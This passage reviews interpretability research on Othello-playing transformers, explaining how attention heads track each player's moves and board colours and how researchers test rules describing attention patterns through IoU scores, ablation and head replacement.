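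The same distinction applies in later layers, except that the streams there also contain results of earlier computation. The next table shows the minimum each rule requires.

| Rule | Needed in the query | Needed in the key | Attention table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine or yours | Odd or even position | Odd or even position, and how late it is | Fixed |
| Last move, opponent's | Nothing specific | How late the position is | Fixed |
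| First move | Nothing specific | Whether it is position 0 | Fixed |
| Fixed distance | Exact position | Exact position | Fixed |
| Named square | Nothing specific | Whether the move was on that square, and whether it is position 0 | Changes with the game |

"Nothing specific" means the query can be the same at every position. A last-move head that attends to the player's own latest move also needs the odd-even sign, like any mine-head.

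Fixed-distance heads need more detailed information about position than the others. No combination of the sign and a preference for recent moves can give distance 2 the highest score, because distance 0 always scores higher. So a head like L0H3, if it really attends mainly two moves back, must match individual positions. The model could represent position $t$ as the point $(\cos\omega t, \sin\omega t)$ on a circle, and the QK circuit could rotate these points by $k$ steps. The score for attending from position $t$ to position $j$ would then be proportional to $\cos(\omega(t-j-k))$, which peaks at distance $k$. Adding terms with other values of $\omega$ would sharpen the peak. It is unknown whether L0H3 works this way.

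Beyond the first layer, a head could easily adapt its attention pattern to the board, because the residual streams contain information about it. Most heads seem not to adapt much. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports that attention patterns over 200 games had a variance of only 0.0007, averaged over the heads.

If a head on the full-sized board perfectly followed a named-square rule, for a square equally likely to be filled at any point in the game, its weights would have an average variance of about 0.02, or 0.01 if the average includes the zeros above the diagonal. With a mean of 0.0007, a network of 64 heads could contain at most two to four such heads, even if all the others had exactly the same pattern in every game. Smaller changes are still possible. The corresponding standard deviation is 0.026, compared with an average weight of only 0.033 in a 59-move table,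 so the moves may still shift a head's exact weights while its overall pattern stays the same.

### How L2H5 finds D5

L2H5 in the 6 by 6 model is one of the exceptions. It attends to position 0 until someone plays D5, so its QK circuit has to detect both that move and the first position.

Linear probes show that both facts are available to the head. In every layer, a probe on the stream accurately identifies the square the player has just filled. By layer 2, the vector that the model originally added for position 0 no longer stands out in the stream, but a new probe with four targets (first position, odd position, even position and last position) was 100% accurate from just after the first attention layer up to layer 6. The model evidently keeps the position information but stores it in different directions from the original ones. This resembles what He and colleagues found in L1H0, where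 features from the first layer repeat information already in the position embedding.

The directions found by the probes make it possible to test the head's weights directly. Placing one direction on the query side of $W_Q W_K^\top$ and another on the key side gives a number for how well the two match. For L2H5, queries from any position after the first match strongly with keys where the latest move was D5. They also match keys at position 0, but less strongly. A simplified version of the score is

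$$s_{tj} = \alpha\,[m_j = \text{D5}] + \beta\,[j = 0], \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 6$. At position 20, if nobody has played D5 yet, position 0 has a score of 6 and the other 20 positions have 0, so position 0 gets 95% of the attention. Once someone has played D5, that move gets 98% and position 0 drops to 2%. The causal mask hides the D5 move until it is played, and the softmax gives most of the attention to the visible position with the highest score, so the head needs no separate mechanism to check whether D5 has occurred.

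The weights in a row must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when there is no D5. Position 0 is a convenient default because it is always available. It is also unambiguous, because the first move in these games can only be B4, C5, D2 or E3, never D5.

If the head attends to the D5 move, its OV circuit adds "D5 is not empty" to the current stream, and if it attends to position 0, the circuit adds "D5 is empty". Attending to many of the other moves would also add "D5 is empty", so a little stray attention to them before D5 is played does no harm.

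One weakness of this reading of the weights is that the expected picture appeared only after multiplying the position-0 direction by ten. The scaling matters because the rule depends on D5 being a better match than position 0, and multiplying one direction changes that comparison. The model's bias terms (constants added to its queries, keys and values) may make the scaling necessary, but this is a guess. Attention patterns from actual games independently support this ranking, since the head switches from position 0 to D5 after the move.

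It is less clear why the model has this head. After the attention step of layer 1, a probe can identify the empty squares almost perfectly, so by layer 2 the model already seems to have the information about D5 that L2H5 supplies.

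## What does the model compute by looking back in this way?

### Which squares are occupied

The simplest fact a head can bring forward from an earlier move is that the square played is no longer empty. This stays true for the rest of the game, whichever player made the move.

Nanda and colleagues looked for this copying in the weights of the original Othello-GPT. They passed the starting vector of each move through the OV circuits of layer 0 and compared the result with the probe direction for "this square is empty". The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares, so copying a move forward writes something close to "not empty". Their probe distinguished empty squares from filled ones 76.8% of the time before the first attention step and 98.9% just after it. The first figure is barely better than guessing from the move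 number, since calling every square outside the centre empty in the first half of the game and filled in the second half would be right about 76% of the time.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note that uses Nanda's probe on the same network, traces information about whether a cell is blank from move to move. In its main example, a player fills B3 at position 29. Attention contributes almost nothing at that position. Instead, the starting vector for B3 activates a single neuron in the first MLP, L0N1442 (neuron 1442 of layer 0), which writes "B3 is not blank". Each of the 60 squares seems to have one such neuron. L0H2 delivers the same information at position 30, nearly all of it from position 29, and L0H3 does so at position 31. The note reports manual checks of 20 of the 50 test games for L0H2 and several for L0H3.

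The note also helps classify these heads. L0H2 attends mostly to the move one step back, but it has the same alternating pattern as L0H0 and L0H7, which attend to moves at all odd distances without the fall-off. So L0H2 is a mine-head whose attention falls off steeply with distance. L0H3 and L0H6 attend to even distances starting from two, which makes L0H3 a yours-head that skips the current position. (The note's summary lists L0H5 in place of L0H6, apparently by mistake.) Nanda and colleagues found the same two groups with the labels reversed, which would be expected if they define "mine" the opposite way.

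For moves further back, the evidence is only indirect. All eight heads in the layer have OV circuits that would write "not blank" for any move they attend to, and the mine-heads and yours-heads together cover the whole game, but the note doesn't measure how much each head contributes for these older moves. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each move little weight. At position 49, for example, such a mine-head gives 4% to each of 25 moves. That can still be enough, because the model only has to distinguish a weak signal from no signal.

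### Copying a colour, or reversing it

Ownership is harder for two reasons. Discs change colour, and the labels "mine" and "yours" swap places after every move.

Suppose the stream at position $j$ records a disc as "mine", and a head copies that record to a later position $t$. If the distance $t-j$ is even, the same player is about to move at both positions, so the disc is still "mine". If the distance is odd, the other player is about to move at $t$, so the label must change to "yours". A yours-head attends to positions at even distances, so it can copy the labels unchanged, while a mine-head attends to positions at odd distances and must reverse them.

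This suggests why the two kinds of head exist. A head's OV circuit is one fixed matrix, applied identically at every position. It can preserve the difference between "mine" and "yours" or reverse it, but it can't do one for even distances and the other for odd distances. A head that attended equally to both players' moves would therefore mix correct labels with reversed ones. A fixed matrix is enough if each head attends to only one player's moves.

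Both operations appear in the game that He and colleagues traced, where layer 2 assembles a record of six neighbouring squares after White's move 8:

- From move 6, also White's, L2H5 brings the fact that one of the squares holds a white disc. The label stays the same.
- From move 7, L2H2 brings the fact that three squares hold black discs. Black had just moved then, so these discs were "yours". At move 8 it is Black's turn again, and the label becomes "mine".
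- From the current position, L2H5 copies the state of the last two squares, including a disc that White's move has just flipped.

These three sources account for only a small part of the resulting feature's strength. According to He and colleagues, most of the other contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning, because the model stores the information several times.

The flip in the third source comes from an earlier step. In layer 0, attention collects the discs placed at moves 6, 7 and 8, which lie on one line, along with their owners. The MLP of layer 1 responds to the combination white, black, white and marks the middle disc as flipped. He and colleagues compare this MLP to an AND gate, which gives a signal only if all its inputs are present.

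### The previous colour circuit

The previous colour circuit is a more general hypothesis about the 8-layer network. Under this hypothesis, the mine-heads and yours-heads together copy forward the colour that each disc had after earlier moves, so each MLP only has to add the new disc and flip the captured discs.

A disc's colour recorded at an earlier move may be out of date. He and colleagues raise this problem for their own model, and suspect that later records of the board or signals about flips usually compensate for outdated records. The hypothesis includes both corrections, since recent moves get more attention and moves that flipped the disc count for more than moves that left it alone.

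The network represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify these discs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flipped discs it finds with the share of discs it labels "flipped" that really were, rises from 0.75 after layer 0 to 0.97 after layer 5. The network also uses this information. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc, the network's average number of errors, judged against a board without that flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

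A flip is especially easy for a head to use because the flipped disc takes the colour of the player who made the move. A mine-head can therefore turn "flipped" straight into "mine", and a yours-head can turn it into "yours". In the OV weights of the 8-layer network, the "flipped" direction affects the colour a head writes more than the other directions compared do. Different heads also respond to flips in different regions of the board.

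We can write a simplified version of the circuit for a single square. Let $c_j$ be $+1$ if the stream at position $j$ records the disc as "mine" and $-1$ if it records it as "yours". Let $f_j$ be 1 if the move at $j$ flipped the disc and 0 otherwise. The combined output of the heads at position $t$ is then

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}\,(-1)^{t-j}\,(c_j - \beta f_j)$$

where $A_{tj}$ is the total attention across heads, scaled to add up to 1, and $\beta$ is the extra weight for a flip. A positive result means "mine" and a negative one "yours". The minus sign before $\beta$ is there because a disc that has just been captured belongs to the player who has just moved.

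The published example concerns square D3 at position 19, where White has just moved. After layer 0, the streams at positions 18 and 19 both record D3 as white. But Black flipped D3 at position 16, so it was black before White's latest move. The table applies the formula to this situation, with made-up weights and made-up records for positions 15 and 17.

| Position | Player who moved | Recorded colour of D3 | Flip of D3 | Weight | Contribution, $\beta=0$ | Contribution, $\beta=3$ |
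|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | White | White | No | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 18 | Black | White | No | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 17 | White | Black | No | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 16 | Black | Black | Yes | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| 15 | White | White | No | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sum | | | | | −0.30 | +0.15 |

Without extra weight for flips, the two mistaken records outweigh the others, and D3 comes out as "yours" (white). With the extra weight, it comes out as "mine" (black). The real attention step in layer 1 also gives "mine", and position 16 contributes most to that result.

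White's move at position 19 then flips D3 back to white. In layer 1, the attention step changes the record of D3 from white to black, its colour before the move. The MLP in the same layer then applies the move, changing the record back to white by writing "flipped" and "yours", mostly through one neuron, L1N1411.

### Agreement of 0.818, compared with what?

A test on 64,000 games measured how much of the attention layers' behaviour the circuit explains, which a single worked example can't show. The test discarded most of what the heads read, keeping only the parts of the residual stream along the "mine", "yours" and "flipped" directions and the direction of the average stream. It then passed these reduced streams through the attention layers and used linear probes to read colours from the output. These colours were compared with those the same probes read from the real attention output,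 excluding empty squares.

The two agreed on 81.8% of the remaining squares. Halfway through a game, with 34 discs on the board, they would disagree on about six. Agreement varied a lot with the layer, the position in the game, and whether the square was on the edge of the board or further in, reaching 97% for some combinations. Keeping only the "flipped" direction gave 76.8%, so most of the agreement remains without any direct record of the colours. The test mistakenly left out a direction for "a player has just placed a disc here", which probably lowered the score for discs that nobody has flipped since they were placed.

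This test simplified what the heads read but kept their actual attention patterns, so the 0.818 result does not measure how closely the heads follow the mine and yours rules. The test also compared against the network's own attention output, including its mistakes, rather than the true board.

A baseline is also missing. With two possible colours, random guessing would score 0.50. Always answering "yours" might do better, at least on the true board, because the player who has just moved has gained discs. After the first move of a game, for example, that player owns four of the five discs.

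A more demanding baseline would assign each disc to the player who placed it and ignore all flips. Garg (2026) measured something close to this on 1,000 random games in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg trained classifiers on short summaries of the move list, with no access to the network. The fullest summary recorded which player had filled each square and how long ago. The best classifier predicted the correct owner for 65% of occupied squares.

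Garg scored the classifiers against the true board, so the difference between 0.818 and 0.65 doesn't measure the circuit's contribution. To measure that, we would have to compare the placement summary with the real attention output in the same way. The circuit would explain a good deal if the summary scored 0.60 there, but would add almost nothing if it scored 0.80. Another useful control would be to reduce the streams to an equal number of random directions.

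After layer 0, the linear probe of Nanda and colleagues classifies 90.9% of all squares correctly, or about 83% of the occupied squares if it gets every empty one right. One layer of attention and one MLP therefore already do much better than the 65% from remembering who placed each disc, and after layer 5 the figure is about 99%. Something in the network must be keeping track of flips from the start.

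### Why the network can't update the board one move at a time

A person following a game from a list of moves would keep a board and change it after each move. If $B_t$ is the board after the move $m_t$, each step is

$$B_t = F(B_{t-1}, m_t)$$

where $F$ places the new disc and flips the captured ones. The rule is short, but each step needs the finished result of the step before.

A transformer can't run this procedure for a whole game. A head in layer 5 can read only the output of layer 4 and below at earlier positions. If the network completes the board at position 18 in layer 5, position 19 can't read that board until layer 6, by which point its own board should already be finished. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board recursively would take about as many layers as there are moves, and Othello-GPT has 8 layers for up to 60 moves. If each layer could apply one move, only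 the first eight positions would end up with a correct board.

The network works on all positions in parallel. Each position gets a rough version of its board in layer 0, and every later layer can improve that version using the equally rough boards at earlier positions. As one would expect from this process, the probe reads the board very accurately within a given layer up to a certain point in the game, and then its accuracy starts to fall.

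Averaging over past moves suits these limits because most discs keep their colour from one move to the next. Suppose each disc has a probability $p$ of changing colour on any move, independently of what happened before. A correct record from $k$ moves ago then still gives the right colour with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-2p)^k}{2}$$

For $p = 0.1$, this is 90% after one move, 76% after three and 55% after ten. A record from ten moves ago is only slightly better than a guess, which is a good reason to favour recent moves. A flip is an exception because it fixes the colour at that moment with certainty, regardless of earlier records.

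Combining several records also cancels out some of their errors. If three records are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because real records come from the same moves and weights, so they share many errors. But the model can compute each record without first finishing another, which makes the method possible in eight layers.

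The last layer's attention heads supply nearly everything the model needs. In one experiment, the final MLP received only the output of layer 0 and the output of its own layer's attention heads, without the direct contribution of the layers in between. Over 1,024 games, the share of illegal top-ranked moves rose from 0.007% to 0.061%. But the information may not come from earlier moves, because the heads can also attend to the current position. The model's representation of the board is complete there by the last layer, and the heads may simply be copying it.

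### The rule for A4, B4 and C4

Averaging recovers the board before the latest move, but the network must still compute which pieces that move captured. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a companion to the note on blank squares, traces one such computation through the first two layers.

It begins with C4 at position 5 of a game, just after a player has filled A4. After layer 0, the probe gives C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "yours". After layer 1, it correctly reads "yours". The largest single contribution to this change comes from the neuron L1N421, which follows a rule across the 50 test games:

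*If a player has just filled A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".*

A4, B4, C4 and D4 lie in a line, with A4 at the edge of the board. If a player moves at A4 and captures the discs on B4 and C4 because they already have a disc on D4, the discs on B4, C4 and D4 all belong to that player after the move. The rule makes sense in that case, but L1N421 doesn't check who owned the discs.

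The model uses a second neuron, L0N377, and three heads, L0H1, L0H4 and L0H5, to check that B4 is occupied. When a player fills A4 and B4 is still blank, L0N377 becomes active and suppresses L1N421. If B4 already appears in the move list, the three heads carry a strong negative signal from that position, which keeps L0N377 inactive, so it does not suppress L1N421. The note does not trace how the model checks C4.

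The attention patterns of these heads stay nearly constant while this happens. The heads attend to earlier moves as usual and don't target B4 specifically, and L0N377 detects B4 from their output. L0H1, L0H4 and L0H5 are also the three heads in layer 0 that belong to neither player's group. This would suit the task, because the rule depends on whether B4 is filled and not on who filled it.

The rule is approximate, because a move at A4 may capture discs in a different direction and leave this line unchanged. Summaries of this work can make the rule sound more exact. For example, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes it as a circuit for the flanking rule, in which a neuron responds to a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs.

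In 13 of the 50 games, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "yours" after the move at A4. In six of these games, one of the squares was blank, and L1N421 correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, both squares were filled but at least one disc was "mine", and the neuron fired anyway. In the remaining 37 games, the neuron fired and both discs were "yours". These make up 84% of the 44 games in which it fired.

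Later layers corrected all seven errors. The affected discs had the right label after layer 1 in one game, after layer 3 in four games and after layer 4 in two. We can't attribute all of the delay to this rule, because in two of the games the probe already read the wrong colour after layer 0, before L1N421 had any effect.

The rule also explains only part of the original example. L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change in C4, and the signal that a player had just filled A4 accounted for about 60% of that neuron's activity. Multiplying these gives the 20 to 25% of the change that the note attributes to the rule. Two more neurons, which also push squares near A4 towards "yours", supplied another 30% of the change.

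### A bag of heuristics

The note ends with the "bag of heuristics" conjecture, that the network learns the board by combining very many rules of this kind. Its proponents think each of Othello-GPT's rules works independently, covers a small part of the board and may be wrong in particular cases, but that the rules add up to the correct board. They present this as a best guess in an interim report, and say they can't exclude a single compact algorithm operating alongside the rules.

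The A4 rule does not carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, which is one argument for their view. A compact program would apply one procedure for capturing discs everywhere, but the network seems to have learned a separate rule for this line. It could do this for many lines, since its MLPs contain 16,384 neurons, compared with 64 attention heads. So even if the heads follow a handful of short rules, the whole algorithm may be very long.

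A second argument is that the probe's readings for a square often rise and fall several times between layers 0 and 4, as one would expect if imperfect rules were correcting one another. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the previous colour circuit also makes the readings change direction. For example, the record of D3 changed twice in one layer when attention recovered the old colour and the MLP flipped it.

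The clearest evidence is about how the model works out which moves are legal, a later stage of the computation. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that each make a move on a particular square legal. For 75% of these patterns, at least one neuron in layers 4 to 6 detects a group that includes the pattern, with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons each have a small effect on the predictions. Removing one from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it supports by an average of 1.5%.

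The case is weaker for the layers that reconstruct the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues found neurons with short rules mainly in layers 5 and 6, and an attempt to explain captures with neurons for individual flips largely failed. Singh and colleagues regard the circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves as a separate mechanism that is not rule-based. Both accounts can be partly right, since attention could carry colours forward in the same way in every game while MLP neurons apply local rules to the result.

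A bag of heuristics should also cause some errors, and Othello-GPT does make them. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves increases during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. But an approximate average over past boards would cause errors too, so this figure doesn't show which of the two accounts is right.

Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probe first reads the whole board correctly with the layer at which the network first ranks the legal moves correctly. From about move 30 onwards, the network sometimes ranks the moves correctly at an earlier layer than the probe can read the board, and this happens more often as the game goes on. Few squares are empty by then, and each is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so the network may be using shortcuts that don't need the full board. But it still uses the board too. When Nanda and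 colleagues changed the board recorded in the network in 1,000 endgames, its predictions followed the altered board with an average of only 0.112 errors.

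## How is a rule tested against the head it describes?

Researchers can test a rule by looking at the head's attention patterns in a few games, calculating how well the rule predicts the patterns in new games, removing the head or part of its pattern, or running the network with the rule's pattern in place of the head's own. The later tests in this list take more work and exclude more mistakes. Most of the evidence for the rules in Othello models comes from looking at patterns and calculating simple scores.

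### Looking at sample games

Hazineh and colleagues illustrate their head types with a single sample game. *othello gpt 1* (2025), the write-up of the 6 by 6 model, takes its rule for L2H5 from two random games and then checks it against the head's weights. Looking at a couple of games is a sensible way to find a rule, but it is easy to miss exceptions in so few. If a head breaks its rule in three games out of ten, two random games will both fit the rule 49% of the time. If fifty random games showed no exceptions, the head would be unlikely to break the rule in more than about 6% of games.

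Pictures of attention patterns also make it hard to judge how much weight a head puts on particular moves. A head produces a chequerboard whether it puts 70% or 99% of its weight on "my" moves.

A head's attention can form a perfect chequerboard without the network relying on that pattern. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when the network is changed. They review experiments in which very different attention patterns led to the same predictions. Looking at a head's attention pattern can therefore make a rule plausible, but testing whether the rule is faithful requires changing the network and comparing the result with what the rule predicts.

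### Agreement in numbers

Let $A$ be the head's attention table for a game and $\hat{A}$ the table the rule predicts. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, compare such tables in language models by their intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{t,j}\min(A_{tj},\hat{A}_{tj})}{\sum_{t,j}\max(A_{tj},\hat{A}_{tj})}$$

Identical tables score 1, and tables that never put weight in the same place score 0. For a single row, the score follows directly from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

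$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |A_{tj}-\hat{A}_{tj}|$$

(In this section $d$ always means this distance and not the number of steps between two moves.) It equals the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one row into the other. To get from $d$ to the IoU, we can write the smaller and larger of any two numbers as

$$\min(a,b)=\frac{a+b-|a-b|}{2}, \qquad \max(a,b)=\frac{a+b+|a-b|}{2}$$

Both rows add up to 1, so summing over the row gives $1-d$ for the minima and $1+d$ for the maxima. Therefore

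$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1-d}{1+d}$$

At an IoU of 0.7, only 18% of the attention weight is in the wrong place, compared with a third at an IoU of 0.5.

The formula also works for a whole table if $d$ is the average over its rows. Averaging the row IoUs instead gives an equal or higher number. For example, with one perfect row and one row at $d=0.5$, the table's IoU is 0.60, while the average of the two row IoUs is 0.67. A published IoU is hard to compare with others unless the paper says which method it used.

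In an invented example, a rule for a mine head gives each of "my" moves half the weight of the one after it. From position 6, the rule predicts weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 on positions 5, 3 and 1. The head's actual weights on those positions are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, with the other 0.05 on position 6.

| Position | Rule | Head | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
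| 5 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.150 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.929 | 1.071 |

The IoU is 0.929/1.071, or about 0.87, and $d$ is 0.071. The rule puts too much weight on position 5. The head puts most of that excess on position 6, where the rule predicts zero weight.

Whether 0.87 is a good score depends on how other rules do on the same row.

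| Rule | IoU |
|---|---|
| Mine, each older move gets 0.6 times the weight | 0.90 |
| Mine, each older move gets half the weight | 0.87 |
| Mine, equal weights | 0.64 |
| Only the previous move | 0.33 |
| Equal weights on all seven positions | 0.31 |
| Yours, each older move gets half the weight | 0.03 |

Most of the score comes from choosing the right player. The rule that weights that player's moves equally scores 0.64, and adding a preference for recent moves raises the score to 0.87, so the equal-weights rule is the baseline for testing that preference. Hayes and colleagues compare their candidate rules with uniform attention and with attention to randomly chosen tokens.

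The factor of 0.6 does better because I chose it after seeing the row. A fair test would fit the factor on some games and calculate the score on others. Using separate games matters even more when someone tries many rules and keeps the best one. No factor could get past 0.905 here, because every mine rule misses the 5% that the head puts on its own position.

A high IoU does not show how much the rule's errors affect the network. The head's output changes by at most $d$ times the largest distance between any two of the vectors it could copy, which is 7% of that distance in the example. Even a bad rule does little harm if the vectors at all positions are nearly the same, but a small error could matter if the misplaced weight falls on a move whose vector is very different.

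Agreement also can't distinguish between rules that make the same predictions on every test game. For example, in games without passes, "moves at odd distances" and "moves of the player about to move" pick out the same moves. A rule that scores well on ordinary games may also score poorly on unusual ones.

### Are the patterns almost constant?

All the rules found in Othello models, except the named-square rule, predict the same table for every game. The main numerical evidence for this comes from the 8-layer Othello-GPT, where the attention patterns have an average variance of 0.0007. The study that measured this variance describes the patterns as almost constant.

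The variance looks small mainly because the weights are small. The standard deviation is 0.026, almost as large as the average weight of 0.033.

A better way to judge the average variance is to calculate it for heads whose attention does change from game to game. The table does this for four invented heads. The averages in the last column include the zeros above the diagonal, where the causal mask allows no attention.

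| Head | Allowed weights only | Including the zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Same table in every game | 0 | 0 |
| New random weights on all available moves in every game | 0.0015 | 0.0008 |
| New random weights on "my" moves in every game | 0.0023 | 0.0012 |
| All the weight on one randomly chosen move | 0.031 | 0.016 |

If the published average includes the zeros, a head with completely random weights, where every way of dividing up the row is equally likely, would look about as constant as the real heads. If the average leaves out the zeros, the real heads vary about half as much as the random head, and about a third as much as a mine-head that divides its weight at random among "my" moves.

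The figure also gives little information about how much weight moves. If it covers only the allowed weights, the average $d$ between a head's pattern in one game and its average pattern could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.40. It would be near 0.02 if a few weights changed a lot, and near 0.40 if many changed a little.

This casts little doubt on the alternation between players, which the even-minus-odd scores support separately. The evidence that the exact weights stay the same across games is much weaker. A head can attend to "my" moves in every game but divide its weight among them differently each time.

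*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer measure for a chess network that treats the 64 squares as tokens. The network computes each attention score by adding a positional bias, which it calculates from the board, to the usual query-key product. The paper uses 30,000 positions from online games to compare attention rows for the same head and query square in different positions. The average correlation was 0.770 for the bias and 0.230 for the query-key product. For different query squares in the same position, it was 0.005 for the bias and 0.816 for the product. The query-key product therefore depends a lot on the position but not much on the query square. The comparison within a position makes the first two correlations easier to interpret, and a similar comparison would help for Othello.

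The most useful measure for testing a rule would be the IoU between the head's pattern in a new game and its average pattern in other games. This is on the same scale as the rule's own score and shows roughly the best score possible for a rule that ignores which moves were played. If the average pattern scores 0.90, a rule that scores 0.87 does nearly as well as such a rule can. If the average pattern scores only 0.60, the head's pattern depends on the moves, and no fixed rule will describe it well.

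### If attention were constant

Suppose each head $h$ really did use one fixed table $C_h$ in every game. Leaving out layer normalisation, the attention step of a layer would become

$$X^{\text{mid}} = X + \sum_h C_h\, X\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

Everything except $X$ would be constant, so the layer would mix the streams at different positions in a fixed, linear way. The output would still differ between games because the streams contain different moves and boards. But where a head attends could no longer depend on those contents, so a head such as L2H5, which attends to the move on D5 wherever it occurs, would be impossible.

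The MLPs would then have to compute any signal that depends on a combination of conditions. In the first layer, for example, attention could add up separate signals for "A4 is filled" and "B4 is filled", but it could not produce a signal that appears only when both are filled. An MLP can do that. This fits the A4 rule in the previous section, where neurons combine the information and the heads hardly change their patterns.

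Constant attention would also let a fixed table replace the QK circuits after training. In the original Othello-GPT, each head's query and key matrices together contain 65,536 numbers. A fixed table for a 59-move game has 1,711 free numbers, and a mine rule has only one, the factor by which the weight falls. A head's attention could therefore be perfectly constant without following a short rule.

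### Removing a head

Ablation tests whether a head matters by removing its output. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Kadem and Zheng point out that this can produce internal states that never occur in normal use, so part of the damage may come from the unusual state rather than the missing information. Mean ablation reduces this problem by replacing the head's output with its average.

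A second difficulty is redundancy. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both does serious damage. About 45 of the 64 heads in the model of Hazineh and colleagues attend to one player's moves, so if removing one of them had little effect, that would not show that the rest of the network does not use this information.

Removing a whole head can show how much the head matters, but it doesn't test the rule, because a large loss of accuracy would be equally compatible with a correct rule and a wrong one. To test the rule, the ablation has to check a specific effect that the rule predicts. For example, the rule for L2H5, combined with what the head's OV circuit writes, predicts that removing the head should affect D5 far more than any other square. The effect on D5 could still be small, because the model already seems to have computed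 which squares are empty by then.

Such a test can control for differences between boards by comparing moves on the same board. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) does this when it ablates each of a chess network's 128 heads in turn and records how the score of a particular move changes.

Researchers can also remove individual weights from an attention pattern. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Like *Chessformer*, this network takes squares as input rather than a list of moves. They suspected that one head, L12H12, carries information from the square where a piece will land two turns later to the square where a piece lands now. One of the 4,096 weights in the head's attention pattern connects those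 two squares. In more than 10% of their puzzles, setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

That experiment removes different parts of the same head's attention pattern, so it tests a claim about where the head attends. The result applies to a selected set of difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. The equivalent test for a mine-head would remove the attention weights on "my" moves in one run and all the other weights in another. The first run would remove most of the head's attention, so a larger effect would be unsurprising. A more informative test would remove equal amounts of weight in each run, for example from recent moves in one and old moves in the other.

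The earlier experiment on Othello-GPT's last layer is also an ablation, in which the final MLP received only the outputs of layer 0 and the last layer's heads. Assuming all 59 positions in each of the 1,024 games were counted, the number of illegal top-ranked moves rose from about 4 to about 37. The F1 score for the full set of legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961.

These results don't test a rule for the last layer's heads. The heads still computed their own attention patterns and copied information from complete residual streams, so the results would be the same whichever short rule described the patterns, or if none did. Replacing the heads' patterns with a rule's, and keeping the rest of the set-up the same, would test that rule.

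### Replacing the pattern

In a head replacement, the network runs as usual except that the rule's table overwrites the head's own. The OV circuit is unchanged and copies information from the positions the rule specifies. If the predictions hardly change, the rule is an adequate substitute for the head's table on those games, even if its IoU is below 1.

Hayes and colleagues have replaced heads in language models with programs that another language model wrote. No published study seems to have replaced heads with rules in a model trained on a board game, so the best available evidence comes from related experiments.

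Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested whether language models need attention that changes with the text. For each head in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of models that read whole sentences at once, they averaged the attention tables over many texts and used that average for every input. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained a small classifier on top for each of six language tasks. Performance fell by 8% on average when they replaced every head, but replacing half of the heads usually caused no major loss. The models that originally performed best tended to lose the most.

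Hassid and colleagues also compared different fixed tables in the smaller version of RoBERTa. The results table gives scores for two of the tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable and finding names in a text. Higher scores are better.

| Attention in every head | Acceptability | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Average of the head's own tables | 0.31 | 0.89 |
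| Weight falls with distance | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Each word attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| No attention output | 0.09 | 0.57 |

For finding names, tables of average attention work almost as well as the original attention. A simple formula based on distance does much worse, although neither depends on the input. Replacing attention with averages therefore tests whether a head needs to react to its input, but not whether a short rule describes the average. The distance formula was also the same for every head, while the rules in Othello differ between heads.

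The 8% may understate the damage, because a new classifier can learn to make up for some of it. Performance fell further when the models had to predict missing words, the task most of them were trained on. Their log perplexity (lower is better) rose by 1 to 1.5 from around 2. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are too specialised in this task to adapt to the change. Othello-GPT would face a similar test, because legal-move accuracy measures the task it was trained on. It might still cope better, since a player's moves always fall on alternate positions, while the words that matter in a sentence can be almost anywhere.

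Singh and colleagues replaced MLP neurons in Othello-GPT with simple rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then substituted the trees' predictions for the activity of all neurons above this threshold, in several layers at once. The network still predicted legal moves well, but its predictions became much worse when the same neurons were removed or fixed at their average activity.

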